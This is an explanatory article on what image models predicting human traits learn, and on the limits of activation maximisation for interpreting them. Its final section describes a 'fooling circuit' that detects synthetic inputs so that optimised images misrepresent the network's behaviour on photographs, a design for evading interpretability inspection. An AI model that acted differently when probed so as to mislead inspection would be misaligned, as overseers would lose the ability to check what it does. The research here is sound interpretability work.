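# Interpreting what image models learn about human traits using optimised synthetic inputs

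## What an image model predicts when it predicts a human trait

An optimised input is an image that a computer makes by repeatedly changing a picture to raise or lower a chosen number in an image model. Researchers make such images to find out what a model has learned. The method is most appealing when nobody can list the relevant visual features in advance, which is often the case for human traits. Programs now predict from photographs how old people are, how trustworthy they look to strangers and whether a judge will jail them, and the people who build these programs often cannot say which parts of the picture the predictions depend on. A face optimised for the highest possible age score should reveal something about the model. How much it reveals depends on what the model was predicting, which is less obvious than the names of the traits suggest.

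### From pixels to a score

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels square, a common size for these models, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a program that turns such a list into a score for a category, such as "cat" or "male". Most classifiers are neural networks, which work in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives the score. When the model predicts a human trait, that number is the trait score, such as a probability of "male" or an age in years. A model that predicts an age is strictly a regression model rather than a classifier, but the two work in the same way up to the last step.

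Training sets the weights. It needs a collection of $N$ photographs, each with a trait label, which is the answer the model should match. If photograph $x_i$ has the label $y_i$ and the model gives it the score $s(x_i)$, a usual measure of error for a quantity like age is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(s(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

The program then computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, that give the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

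The same calculus works when the weights are fixed and the pixels can change. The gradient of the score with respect to the picture has one entry for each of its 150,528 numbers, and together the entries give the small change to the picture that would alter the score most. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) illustrate this in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* with a two-input model. If the score is $3x_1 + 0x_2$, the gradient is $(3, 0)$, so raising the first input raises the score and changing the second has no effect. In a deep network the entries change from picture to picture, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Many methods for making optimised inputs follow this gradient step by step.

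The formula for $L$ contains only scores and labels, with no term for wrinkles, jawlines or hair. Training therefore favours any pattern in the pixels that brings the scores closer to the labels on the training photographs, whether or not a person would count that pattern as part of the trait.

In *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, Bárdos-Deák, Király and Kerepesi (2026) took a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, replaced its last layer with a single output, and trained it to predict age from mug shots of Illinois prisoners, using the squared error above. Its predictions missed the true age by an average of 3.1 years on front-view mug shots of prisoners it had never processed, 4.6 years on mug shots from another collection, and 9.2 years on ordinary photographs of famous people. The researchers attributed the last figure mainly to varied lighting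 and poses and partly to wrong ages in that collection, so some of what the model had learned was specific to mug shots.

### Four kinds of label

A model can at best reproduce its labels, so the source of the labels decides what the score is a prediction of.

Some labels are recorded facts. In the Illinois data, age was the date of admission minus the date of birth. This age can be slightly inaccurate because the prison service sometimes updates its photographs, so a picture may be newer than the recorded age. The researchers restricted the admission dates to reduce the number of such pictures.

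Other labels are self-reports, such as the race that people tick on a form. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* used people's own accounts of their personality. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used self-reported political orientation. Given pairs of one liberal and one conservative, a face-based model correctly told them apart 72% of the time.

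An impression is a label that other people supply after looking at the picture. Trustworthiness is the standard example. Raters judge whether the face looks trustworthy, but nobody has measured whether the person keeps promises. "Gender" in large image collections is usually an impression too, because annotators assigned it by eye, so careful authors write "perceived gender".

The last kind is a decision somebody made about the person. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model on judges' orders to detain or release defendants before trial, and they say explicitly that it predicts the behaviour of judges, not defendants.

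One photograph can have all of these at once. The mug shots in that study came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Public records gave the defendant's age and the judge's order, and online workers rated the faces for trustworthiness on a nine-point scale. If someone had also asked the defendants how they vote, the photographs would have had a self-reported label too. Four models trained on the same photographs could then learn different things, because each would be trained to predict a different label.

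Labels with similar names can also measure different things. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chronological age from apparent age, the age that observers assign to a face. Observers judge young adults to be about four years older than they are and old adults about five years younger, and they judge a smiling face to be older than the same face at rest. A smile should therefore raise the score of a model that matches apparent age perfectly, but the same response would be a mistake in a model of chronological age.

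Another difficulty is that impressions are correlated. A face that strikes people as trustworthy also tends to strike them as feminine and not criminal. In *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) fitted separate models to ratings of 183 portraits on 14 attributes, then tested each model on ratings it was not meant to predict. In one test on new faces, the model for "trustworthy" predicted ratings of "feminine" and "criminal" better than ratings of "trustworthy". A model's output label is therefore the name of a column in the training data, and may poorly describe what the model learned.

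### What accuracy leaves open

A model that predicts gender well may be relying partly on things other than what men and women look like. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict perceived gender in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, after removing parts of the pictures. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen picture labelled "male" and one labelled "female" in the right order; guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 93.4% with whole pictures and still 70.8% when a solid rectangle covered the person completely. A much simpler model given only the average red, green and blue of each picture reached 58.0%, probably because many of the men stood on grassy sports fields while many of the women appeared in close-up.

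Meister and colleagues trained a new model for each kind of masking, so the AUC of 70.8% means that a model can predict fairly well from the surroundings alone. It does not tell us whether the model trained on whole pictures relied on them. When the researchers blacked out the background and kept the person, the AUC was 92.7%, so the surroundings are nearly unnecessary for a very good prediction. The model trained on whole pictures could have reached its 93.4% by using the surroundings heavily or hardly at all. Accuracy therefore does not reveal what a model learned, because several different sets of features would produce the same number.

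A model predicting a trait from portraits may use hair, lighting or the angle of the head as well as facial shape. Keles and colleagues compared models that used measured proportions, such as nose width and face length, with models built on an object-recognition network. Averaged over attributes and test sets, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.38 for the measurements and 0.43 for the object network. When the researchers turned the test portraits grey, removed the hair or evened out the brightness, the object network's correlations fell by 0.28 on average. Some of that fall may have occurred because the edited portraits were unlike anything the model was fitted to, but hair, colour and lighting evidently affected its predictions. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* describes a reanalysis in which a handful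 of yes/no questions about grooming and other personal presentation did almost as well as the face model.

*SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains among the documented shortcuts in models that detect a collapsed lung from medical images. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a model that responds to the drain can score well on patients who have already been diagnosed.

### Where, but not how

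The most common way to interpret such a model is with a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which overlays colour on the pixels of the picture that matter most to the score. Many heatmaps use the gradient directly, showing strong colour where a small change in the pixels would change the score a lot.

Heatmaps can be informative when they highlight an unexpected part of the face. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) expected a gender classifier to depend on the jaw, the cheeks and the area around the mouth, where facial hair grows, but the heatmap highlighted the corners of the eyes. The paper guessed that eye make-up was the cause, since the model had learned from photographs of celebrities. The heatmap could not confirm this, so the study collected pictures of people with and without eye make-up and compared the classifier's scores.

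A heatmap does not show the direction of the change. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of a cat detector whose heatmap marks the whiskers. A reader still can't tell whether longer, shorter or less even whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives the clearest demonstration, by comparing a classifier for "pointy nose" with a classifier for "big nose". Changes that raise one score tend to lower the other, yet three heatmap methods marked the same patch of nose for both. Ludwig and Mullainathan's own heatmap for an age model had a more basic problem. Age affects almost every part of a face, so the map highlighted almost everything. The heatmap for the Illinois model marks the nose, mouth and eyes, from which a reader learns little about ageing.

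An optimised input fills this gap by showing the changed face, for example with a narrower or wider nose. This is useful, but it also makes it easy to read too much into the picture.

### Four claims about one picture

Suppose a computer starts from a portrait, raises a perceived-gender classifier's score for "male" as far as it can, and the chin and upper lip come out covered in stubble. People who publish such a picture tend to make one of four claims about it, each reaching further from the picture than the one before:

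1. This image raises the score.
2. The model responds to stubble in real photographs when stubble alone varies.
3. A stated share of the model's accuracy depends on stubble.
4. Stubble goes with the trait among people.

The question throughout is what evidence carries a reader from each claim to the next.

Running the classifier on the portrait before and after the alteration is enough to show that the score rises. But "stubble" is one person's description of what changed. The skin may also have darkened and the brow grown heavier, and the rise in the score results from all of these changes together.

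If a model responds to stubble, then stubble is a used feature, meaning that changing it alone changes the trait score. Testing this requires an edit that changes only the stubble. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) comes close to such a test. Removing most of the facial hair from one man's picture switched the classifier's answer to "female", while adding make-up to the same face barely moved the score. Heatmaps for this classifier had been mostly inconclusive. However, one face is limited evidence. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) summarises a broader experiment in which Balakrishnan and colleagues systematically manipulated attributes of face images. They found that hair length, age and facial hair biased gender predictions, but skin colour did not.

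A model can respond strongly to stubble even if stubble contributes little to its accuracy, because most faces have none. In one set of photographs in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022), automatic labelling found facial hair in 25% of the men's pictures and none of the women's. A rule that used only facial hair would rank the man above the woman in a quarter of all man–woman pairs and tie in the rest. If a coin toss settled each tie, the rule would be right 62.5% of the time. Facial hair could contribute more only in combination with other features. Similarly, a feature common among misclassified faces may not explain the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports that most of the darker-skinned women whom a commercial classifier had taken for men had short hair. But when the researchers cropped the hair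 out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the faces alone, the gap in accuracy between groups remained.

Whether the claim about people is true doesn't depend on what any model does. The count of facial hair supports it for that set of photographs without using a gender classifier. For a perceived-gender classifier, the claim also needs to specify which trait it means, because stubble could be associated with being a man or with annotators writing "male", and the two may not match for every face. A model can also learn to use a feature because of a pattern found only in its training pictures. If the eye-corner classifier did learn from celebrities' make-up, it learned something about how celebrities present themselves to cameras, and finding out whether the pattern holds for other people would require counting make-up among them.

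## Making the image that maximises a model's score

Activation maximisation keeps a trained model's weights fixed and changes the image to raise one chosen number in the model as high as the program can. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. The basic method needs only the network and its gradient, with no photographs or second model. It produces images that nobody can interpret, and most later work has tried to make them interpretable without adding content unrelated to the model.

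### The formula and the loop

Let $x$ be a picture and $f(x)$ the number that the researcher wants to raise, either the trait score or a signal somewhere inside the network. The method looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr],$$

where "arg max" stands for the picture that makes the bracket largest. The term $R(x)$, called a regulariser, is a penalty that grows as the picture becomes less like a photograph in some measurable way, for instance by having extreme pixel values. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and in the plain form it is zero.

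Nobody can try every possible picture, so the program climbs in small steps:

1. It fills a picture with random noise.
2. It runs the picture through the network and records $f(x)$.
3. It computes the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ with respect to the picture.
4. It changes the picture by the rule $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla f(x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. If there is a penalty, it follows $\nabla f(x) - \lambda\nabla R(x)$ instead.
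5. It goes back to step 2 and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 rounds. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set the standard recipe, uses 2,560. Reversing the sign in step 4 produces a picture with a very low score. In either direction, the search usually stops at the most extreme score near its starting point, which may not be the most extreme score possible, so starting from different noise can produce a different picture.

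The two-input model from the previous section, with its score of $3x_1 + 0x_2$, shows what the penalty does. Without a penalty, the program raises $x_1$ forever and never changes $x_2$, which keeps its initial noise. With the penalty $R(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the best choice is $x_1 = 3/(2\lambda)$ and $x_2 = 0$. The penalty therefore limits $x_1$ and also removes the noise from $x_2$, which has no effect on the score. Removing this noise matters in a real picture because a reader cannot tell by looking which pixels the program changed and which it didn't.

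### Choosing the number to raise

The obvious target is the model's output. For an age model this is the predicted age, and since the last layer of such a model usually just adds up weighted inputs, nothing stops the program at 100 years. A gender classifier with two outputs is trickier. It first computes a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and then turns the two logits $z_m$ and $z_f$ into probabilities:

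$$P(\text{male}) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_m}+e^{z_f}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_m-z_f)}}.$$

This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so a program can maximise it by removing everything that raises $z_f$ from the picture, without adding anything that raises $z_m$. The resulting picture would be labelled "male", though "not female" would be a better description. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures by maximising logits instead of probabilities, but they were not certain that this was the reason.

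A researcher can also look inside the network by maximising the output of one of its filters. Many image networks slide the same small filter over every part of the picture, and the filter's outputs at all positions make up a channel. The program can maximise the output at one position or over the whole channel.

A concept such as "beard" may have no unit of its own and correspond instead to a combination of many units. The activations of a layer are a list of numbers $h(x)$, which one can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A combination of units is then a direction $v$ in that space. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, maximise

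$$f(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot v}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

which is high when the layer's activations point along $v$, however large or small they are.

Searching a collection for the highest-scoring photographs is easier than optimising an image from noise, but the optimised image can give better evidence of what raises the score. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using lawn mowers as an example. Photographs of mowers tend to include grass, so the network could be responding to the mower, the grass or both. If grass appears in an image that started as noise, it is more likely that grass raises the score. Similarly, the photographs with the highest "male" scores will include stubble, short hair and perhaps sports fields because photographs of men do. The argument holds as long as the grass or stubble appeared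 in the optimised image because it raised the score, but several of the remedies below can introduce such features for other reasons.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

Olah and colleagues ran the loop without a penalty on GoogLeNet, a network trained to recognise everyday objects. The resulting pictures were mostly fine, meaningless grain, to which the network responded strongly. This grain is called high-frequency because its brightness rises and falls many times over a short distance.

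The large number of inputs is part of the explanation. Suppose a picture has 150,528 pixel values, each with a slope of only 0.001. If the program moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction helps, the score rises by about 1.5, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Grain can raise the score through all of these values at once, while a wrinkle or a moustache has to raise it through a few thousand pixels that change together in a particular arrangement.

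The network's design adds to the problem. To save computation, many networks move their filters two or more pixels at a time, or keep only a summary of each small block of outputs. Some pixels then feed into more calculations than their neighbours do, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues thought this was an important cause of the grain but did not claim to understand the grain fully. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks can use fine patterns that people do not recognise, so some of the grain may reflect what the network learned.

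Gradient ascent is also a common way to make adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An adversarial example stays close to the original photograph, whereas activation maximisation starts from noise and can change the image without limit. Both exploit the many directions in pixel space that change the score a great deal but mean nothing to a human viewer. An image of static may therefore get a higher "male" score than any photograph of a man.

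### Making the picture readable

The oldest remedies are penalties on the pixels. A norm penalty, $R(x)=\sum_i x_i^2$ with values measured from mid-grey, discourages extreme brightness and colour. A smoothness penalty called total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\bigl(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\bigr).$$

This penalty is high for grainy areas and zero for flat ones. Blurring the picture a little at every step has a similar effect. *SALVE* (2025) still combines both penalties to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of signals, few of them active at a time. But smoothness penalties suppress real detail along with grain, including edges, as Olah and colleagues note. In faces, stubble, wrinkles and eyelashes are all fine detail, so a smooth chin in the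 result may reflect the penalty rather than the model.

Another way to reduce grain is to shift, scale or rotate the picture slightly at random before each step, so that the program optimises the average score over many small displacements. A checkerboard that scores well only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters then loses its advantage, while an eye still scores well after moving two pixels. Olah and colleagues' recipe shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small movements helped a lot, especially when combined with some control of high frequencies.

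Another approach is to adjust the waves that make up a picture instead of its pixels. The Fourier transform writes any picture as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Photographs are mostly broad waves. Olah and colleagues had the program adjust the waves after rescaling them so that fine waves no longer had an advantage. This doesn't change which picture scores highest, but it changes the program's route and therefore which peak it reaches. MACO, a later and stricter method from Fel and colleagues (2023), fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and changes only the phases. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the units that contribute to a prediction, and states that it keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. That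 claim is too strong, because a portrait with scrambled phases still has the magnitudes of a natural image but no longer shows a face.

The most powerful remedy is a learned image prior, meaning a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen and colleagues took a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $y$, the code, into a picture. It had learned to rebuild photographs of everyday things from the activations that they caused in a late layer of a classifier. The program then searches for a code instead of a picture:

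$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[f(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\bigr], \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

The gradient runs back from the chosen unit through the classifier to the picture, then through the generator to the code. The program can only make pictures that the generator can produce, so the grain largely disappears. The published images of objects such as candles and lawn mowers look almost real.

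The researchers in that study tried many settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was, so an image's readability is weak evidence of how well it represents the unit. For units inside the network, the generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly, worse than earlier methods with hand-made penalties did. Generators trained only on faces later solved that problem, as "Realistic faces made by searching inside an image generator" describes.

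Olah and colleagues place all these remedies on a scale from no constraint to a strong prior. An unconstrained image comes entirely from the model but is illegible. A strong prior makes the image lifelike, but it may be unclear which parts came from the model and which from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the overall structure of their images came from the classifier, but the same doubt applies to each new generator.

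### What the method returned for models of people

The most recent of the early results on human traits dates from 2021, and hardly any of them included a test of the interpretation.

The earliest study, *Predicting and visualizing psychological attributions with a deep neural network* (Grant, Sahm and colleagues, 2015), is often grouped with work on optimised inputs, but it used real photographs instead of optimising new images. The researchers trained small networks on 2,222 face photographs that volunteers had rated for 22 attributes, such as happy, trustworthy and intelligent. The networks predicted whether a face was in the upper or lower half of the ratings, and were right 72% of the time on average. To see why, the researchers ran photographs through a network, projected the activation for one attribute back onto the pixels and averaged the results over all the faces. They also separated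 the contributions that raised the score from those that lowered it. The contributions that raised the "happy" score looked like a smile. For "trustworthy", the nose and cheekbones stood out, and the researchers noted that psychologists had found the same regions important. This is a loose check, because it does not show whether the network, like people, scored narrow noses higher. The researchers warned against reading much into the colours in the pictures, and suggested training a network on grey photographs to find out whether colour mattered.

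Cate, Dalvi and Hussain (2017), in *DeepFace*, used activation maximisation. They took VGG-Face, a network trained on two million celebrity photographs, and retrained it to recognise 73 attributes in pictures of public figures, with an average accuracy of about 82% on new pictures. They started from the average of all training photographs plus a little noise, then changed this image to raise the outputs for "black", "black hair", "middle-aged", "smiling" and "male" together. The result had several noses and several sets of eyes and eyebrows. They also saw some black hair and a more masculine face in it, but did not test this impression.

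The extra noses appear because, if one nose raises the score, a second elsewhere may raise it further, and the formula has no term for the number of noses on a face. Zhu and Cangelosi got swarms of ladybirds from the "ladybird" output of one small network for a similar reason. Cate and colleagues concluded that their network had learned what noses and eyes look like. It probably had, since the average photograph contains only one face and cannot have supplied the extra features. But VGG-Face had learned to tell faces apart before anyone retrained it on attributes, so the noses are little evidence of what the network uses to classify a face as middle-aged or male.

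Song, Atalla and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to see people like people*, predicted 40 rated impressions using the same 2,222 photographs. They fed the activations of an object-recognition network into a simple regression, whose attractiveness predictions correlated with the average human rating at 0.75. They found the image optimised for attractiveness hard to interpret, although it seemed to emphasise the eyes. They also optimised images for the nine internal units that contributed most to the prediction. These showed no particular facial patterns, which is unsurprising because the network was trained on objects. When they started from a real face instead of noise, the result accentuated the eyes, nose, cheeks and outline. They found this consistent with the photographs that activated the same nine units most strongly. However, both kinds of evidence come from the same model, and the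 study did not test whether editing the eyes or cheeks in a photograph changed the predicted rating.

The most careful work of this period studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained without trait labels. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units near the end of its image network that responded to particular people, to emotions, or to traits such as gender, age or a moustache. A happiness unit responded to smiles and also to the written word "joy". Since one optimised picture cannot easily show both a smile and a word, the researchers steered the optimisation towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text, by adding the signal from a small classifier for that theme. The happiness unit's "face" picture therefore shows a face because the researchers asked for one, and only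 the expression is informative about the unit.

They then checked some of their interpretations against real pictures. For a unit that they associated with Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and a person who could not see the activations sorted the images into categories. Of the images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. They did a similar count for a unit they called "mental illness", but not for the gender and age units. Such a count shows what a strong activation usually means but not how many pictures of Trump the unit misses, so they also measured its response to photographs of named politicians and other public figures. They stated that the emotion units respond to cues in the picture, which may not match what the person in it feels. Inspecting units one by one can also miss something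 that a model has learned. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the company's summary, reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers never found a San Francisco unit.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, write that activation maximisation has made limited progress in recent years, partly because its images are hard to interpret, and that the field has largely moved to heatmaps. Their version searches over words instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, an image generator draws the sentence, and the gradient of the classifier's score is used to change the choice of words. The result is a realistic picture with a description attached. They applied the method to image collections that included face photographs. Searching over words limits what the method can show about a model of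 human traits, since a prompt can specify a beard but there is no word for a jaw two millimetres wider. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object more generally that text is an information bottleneck.

Zhou and colleagues also give the clearest account of what the penalty $R$ is for. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a picture among natural images. Instead of looking for one best picture, they draw many from

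$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, $q$ gives ordinary images, and a larger $\beta$ favours those that activate the chosen feature. Of all distributions with the same average activation, $q$ departs least from that of natural images. Taking logarithms shows that the older method's $x^{*}$, from the first formula, is the most probable image under $q$ when $R(x) = -\log p(x)$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Norms and smoothness penalties are therefore rough estimates of how improbable an image is.

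Even with a perfect $p$, the single most probable picture could look strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a real sequence almost always includes about 40 tails. Similarly, an image that is extreme in every respect is a poor sample of what activates a unit, which is a good reason to draw many images. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, not on trait scores. In practice, their $p$ comes from an image generator, so it is still unclear what the generator contributed.

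In a recent study of everyday objects, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether a direction that supposedly stands for a concept really does. The usual way to find such a direction is to train a simple classifier on a layer's activations for 50 pictures that contain the concept and 50 that do not, then take the direction that separates the two sets. They did this for 148 concepts in a standard object-recognition network, and the classifiers were right 81% of the time. They then trained a second set of classifiers without any pictures of the concept. For "horse", they used pictures without horses that the first classifier had mistaken for horse pictures. These classifiers still recognised the real concepts 74% of the time, so much of the usual accuracy must come from things that accompany the concept.

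The problem was visible in the optimised image for the usual "car" direction, which contained what looked like vegetation and stretches of road. The researchers also found directions by training on outlines that marked where the object was in each picture. Optimised images for these directions had less road around the cars, less water around the boats and less grass around the horses.

Unlike in the face work, the researchers then tested this interpretation on photographs. If the usual directions depend on background, replacing the background should reduce their accuracy more than that of the outline-based directions. As predicted, the accuracy of the usual classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%, while that of the outline-based ones fell from 63% to 59%. The outline-based directions are no simple replacement, however, because they were much less accurate on ordinary photographs.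 A direction for "trustworthy" or "elderly" in a face model could be just as mixed, and generating an optimised image and then testing the model on altered photographs would help to find out.

For "building", heatmaps showed that many directions relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a sign of open sky. The optimised images did not readily reveal this reliance.

### What the finished picture establishes

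On its own, activation maximisation supports only the first of the four claims in the previous section, that this image raises the score. The program may have worked with shifted copies of the picture or with pixel values that no image file can store, so the score to report is the saved file's. Comparing that score with those of real photographs also helps, because optimised inputs often score far higher, and *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* gives a striking example.

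This 2026 study optimised a picture for the part of a brain-activity model that represents the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. The picture activated that part about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The study warns that this does not mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

A control can show whether the patterns come from what the network learned or from the procedure. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) repeated its optimisation on an untrained network with random weights. Patterns that appear in both sets of pictures come from the network's design or the regulariser. For a trait model, a stricter control would be the same network before training on the trait. This would have shown whether the noses in Cate and colleagues' picture came from that training.

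A model may also respond to features that are missing from the optimised image. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimised image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images that were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated it. An age model may respond to grey hair, wrinkles and glasses, but one optimisation run from one patch of noise may produce only the wrinkles.

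## Whether an optimised image describes how the model treats real photographs

People who interpret an optimised image usually reason in three steps:

1. This image gives the unit its highest activation.
2. Whatever gives a unit its highest activation shows what the unit detects.
3. Therefore the unit detects the same thing in ordinary photographs.

With a gender classifier, stubble in the optimised image becomes the claim that stubble in a portrait raises the score for "male".

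Step 1 is almost true by construction, although the search may have stopped at a local peak. But the model may still score another output higher. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used a version of Olah and colleagues' method to make pictures for every class in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model was ResNet-50, a common object-recognition network. It assigned only 21% of the pictures to the class whose logit the program had raised. The others contained irrelevant patterns that raised another class's logit even more.

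Step 2 is the premise that most needs testing. Erhan and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the pattern a unit responds to most strongly could be a good first approximation of what the unit does. Olah and colleagues went further, arguing that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) quotes both statements and gives the most thorough test of the premise so far.

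### How little a maximum can reveal

Suppose that two gender classifiers receive only two numbers about a face, the amount of stubble $u$ and the amount of make-up $v$, each between 0 and 1. Their scores for "male" are

$$f_A = 0.9u + 0.1(1-v), \qquad f_B = 0.1u + 0.9(1-v).$$

Both models give their highest score, 1, to a face with full stubble and no make-up, and their lowest score, 0, to a face with full make-up and no stubble. Without a penalty, activation maximisation would therefore return the same pictures and scores for both. But the first model gives an unshaven actor in heavy stage make-up ($u = v = 1$) a score of 0.9, while the second gives him 0.1.

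Geirhos and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. They assume that the reader has more information than the method can really deliver, namely the true highest- and lowest-scoring images and their scores. The reader may then use any rule to predict the scores of other images. One rule ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. They show that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any function in several broad families, the same family contains another function with identical extremes for which the rule's prediction on some image is wrong by at least half the range.

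The proof uses two functions of one input $x$ between 0 and 1. One stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1. The other rises to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. They agree at both ends, but at the midpoint one gives 0 and the other gives 1. A reader who predicts $p$ there is off by $p$ for one function and by $1-p$ for the other, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. The reader also cannot tell from the values at the ends whether a new image will score nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

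Knowing more about the function gives only limited help in predicting its scores. Knowing that it is a neural network doesn't help, because a large enough network can reproduce both functions in the proof. Knowing that training minimised the network's average error doesn't help either, because each of the two functions could result from some set of training data. Both functions also only ever rise with the input, so knowing that the score does this doesn't help. If the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, the unavoidable prediction error falls from half the range to a quarter, but the reader still can't tell whether a score will be above or below the midpoint.

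A known limit on how steeply the score can change helps if the limit is tight, but not if it would let the score climb from its lowest to its highest value within half the distance between the two extreme images. Adversarial examples suggest that scores in ordinary networks can change much more steeply than that.

The only functions for which Geirhos and colleagues prove that prediction always succeeds are constant functions and straight lines in a single input, where two points fix the line. With two or more inputs, even a weighted sum can be ambiguous, as the stubble and make-up models show. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty might remove this ambiguity. With a strong enough norm penalty, measured from the middle of each range, the program would move stubble nine times as far as make-up for the first model, and the reverse for the second. But this works because each formula has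 the same slopes everywhere, whereas a deep network's slopes change from picture to picture.

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. They note that their counterexamples are very simple, so training could plausibly produce them, but they leave open how often it does. Answering that would require a much better theory of what training tends to produce. For human traits, though, the counterexamples are quite ordinary. In a collection where almost every face with stubble has no make-up and most faces with make-up have no stubble, the two classifiers above would fit the labels about equally well, and training could end with either.

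### Networks built to show a false picture

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose optimised images have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. They started with Inception-V1, another name for the GoogLeNet network that Olah and colleagues had used, and added what they call a fooling circuit. It has six units. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of a unit that responds to donuts. A small detector $E$ outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic picture. With a constant $k$ larger than either activation, the other three units compute

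$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C.$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B = 0$ and $C = F$, and unit $A$ responds exactly as the feather unit does. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so $C = 0$ and $B = D$. Optimising an image to maximise $A$ therefore produces a donut, although donuts in photographs have no effect on $A$.

The trick depends on the detector, which must recognise every stage of the optimisation, starting with the noise. The researchers trained it on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 pictures saved at different stages, and it was right 99.49% of the time on new images. They then gave every output unit its own circuit, so that the optimised image for each class showed that of another class. The network's top answer was still correct for 68.744% of photographs, compared with 69.146% before the change. In another version, they replaced the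 donut unit with a filter containing a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, and the optimised image showed the painting. The detector worked just as well when they switched off the random shifts and rotations usually used during optimisation.

Anyone who inspects the network's design can easily discover this deception, because the detector is an extra part. The optimised images for the original donut and feather units also remain accurate.

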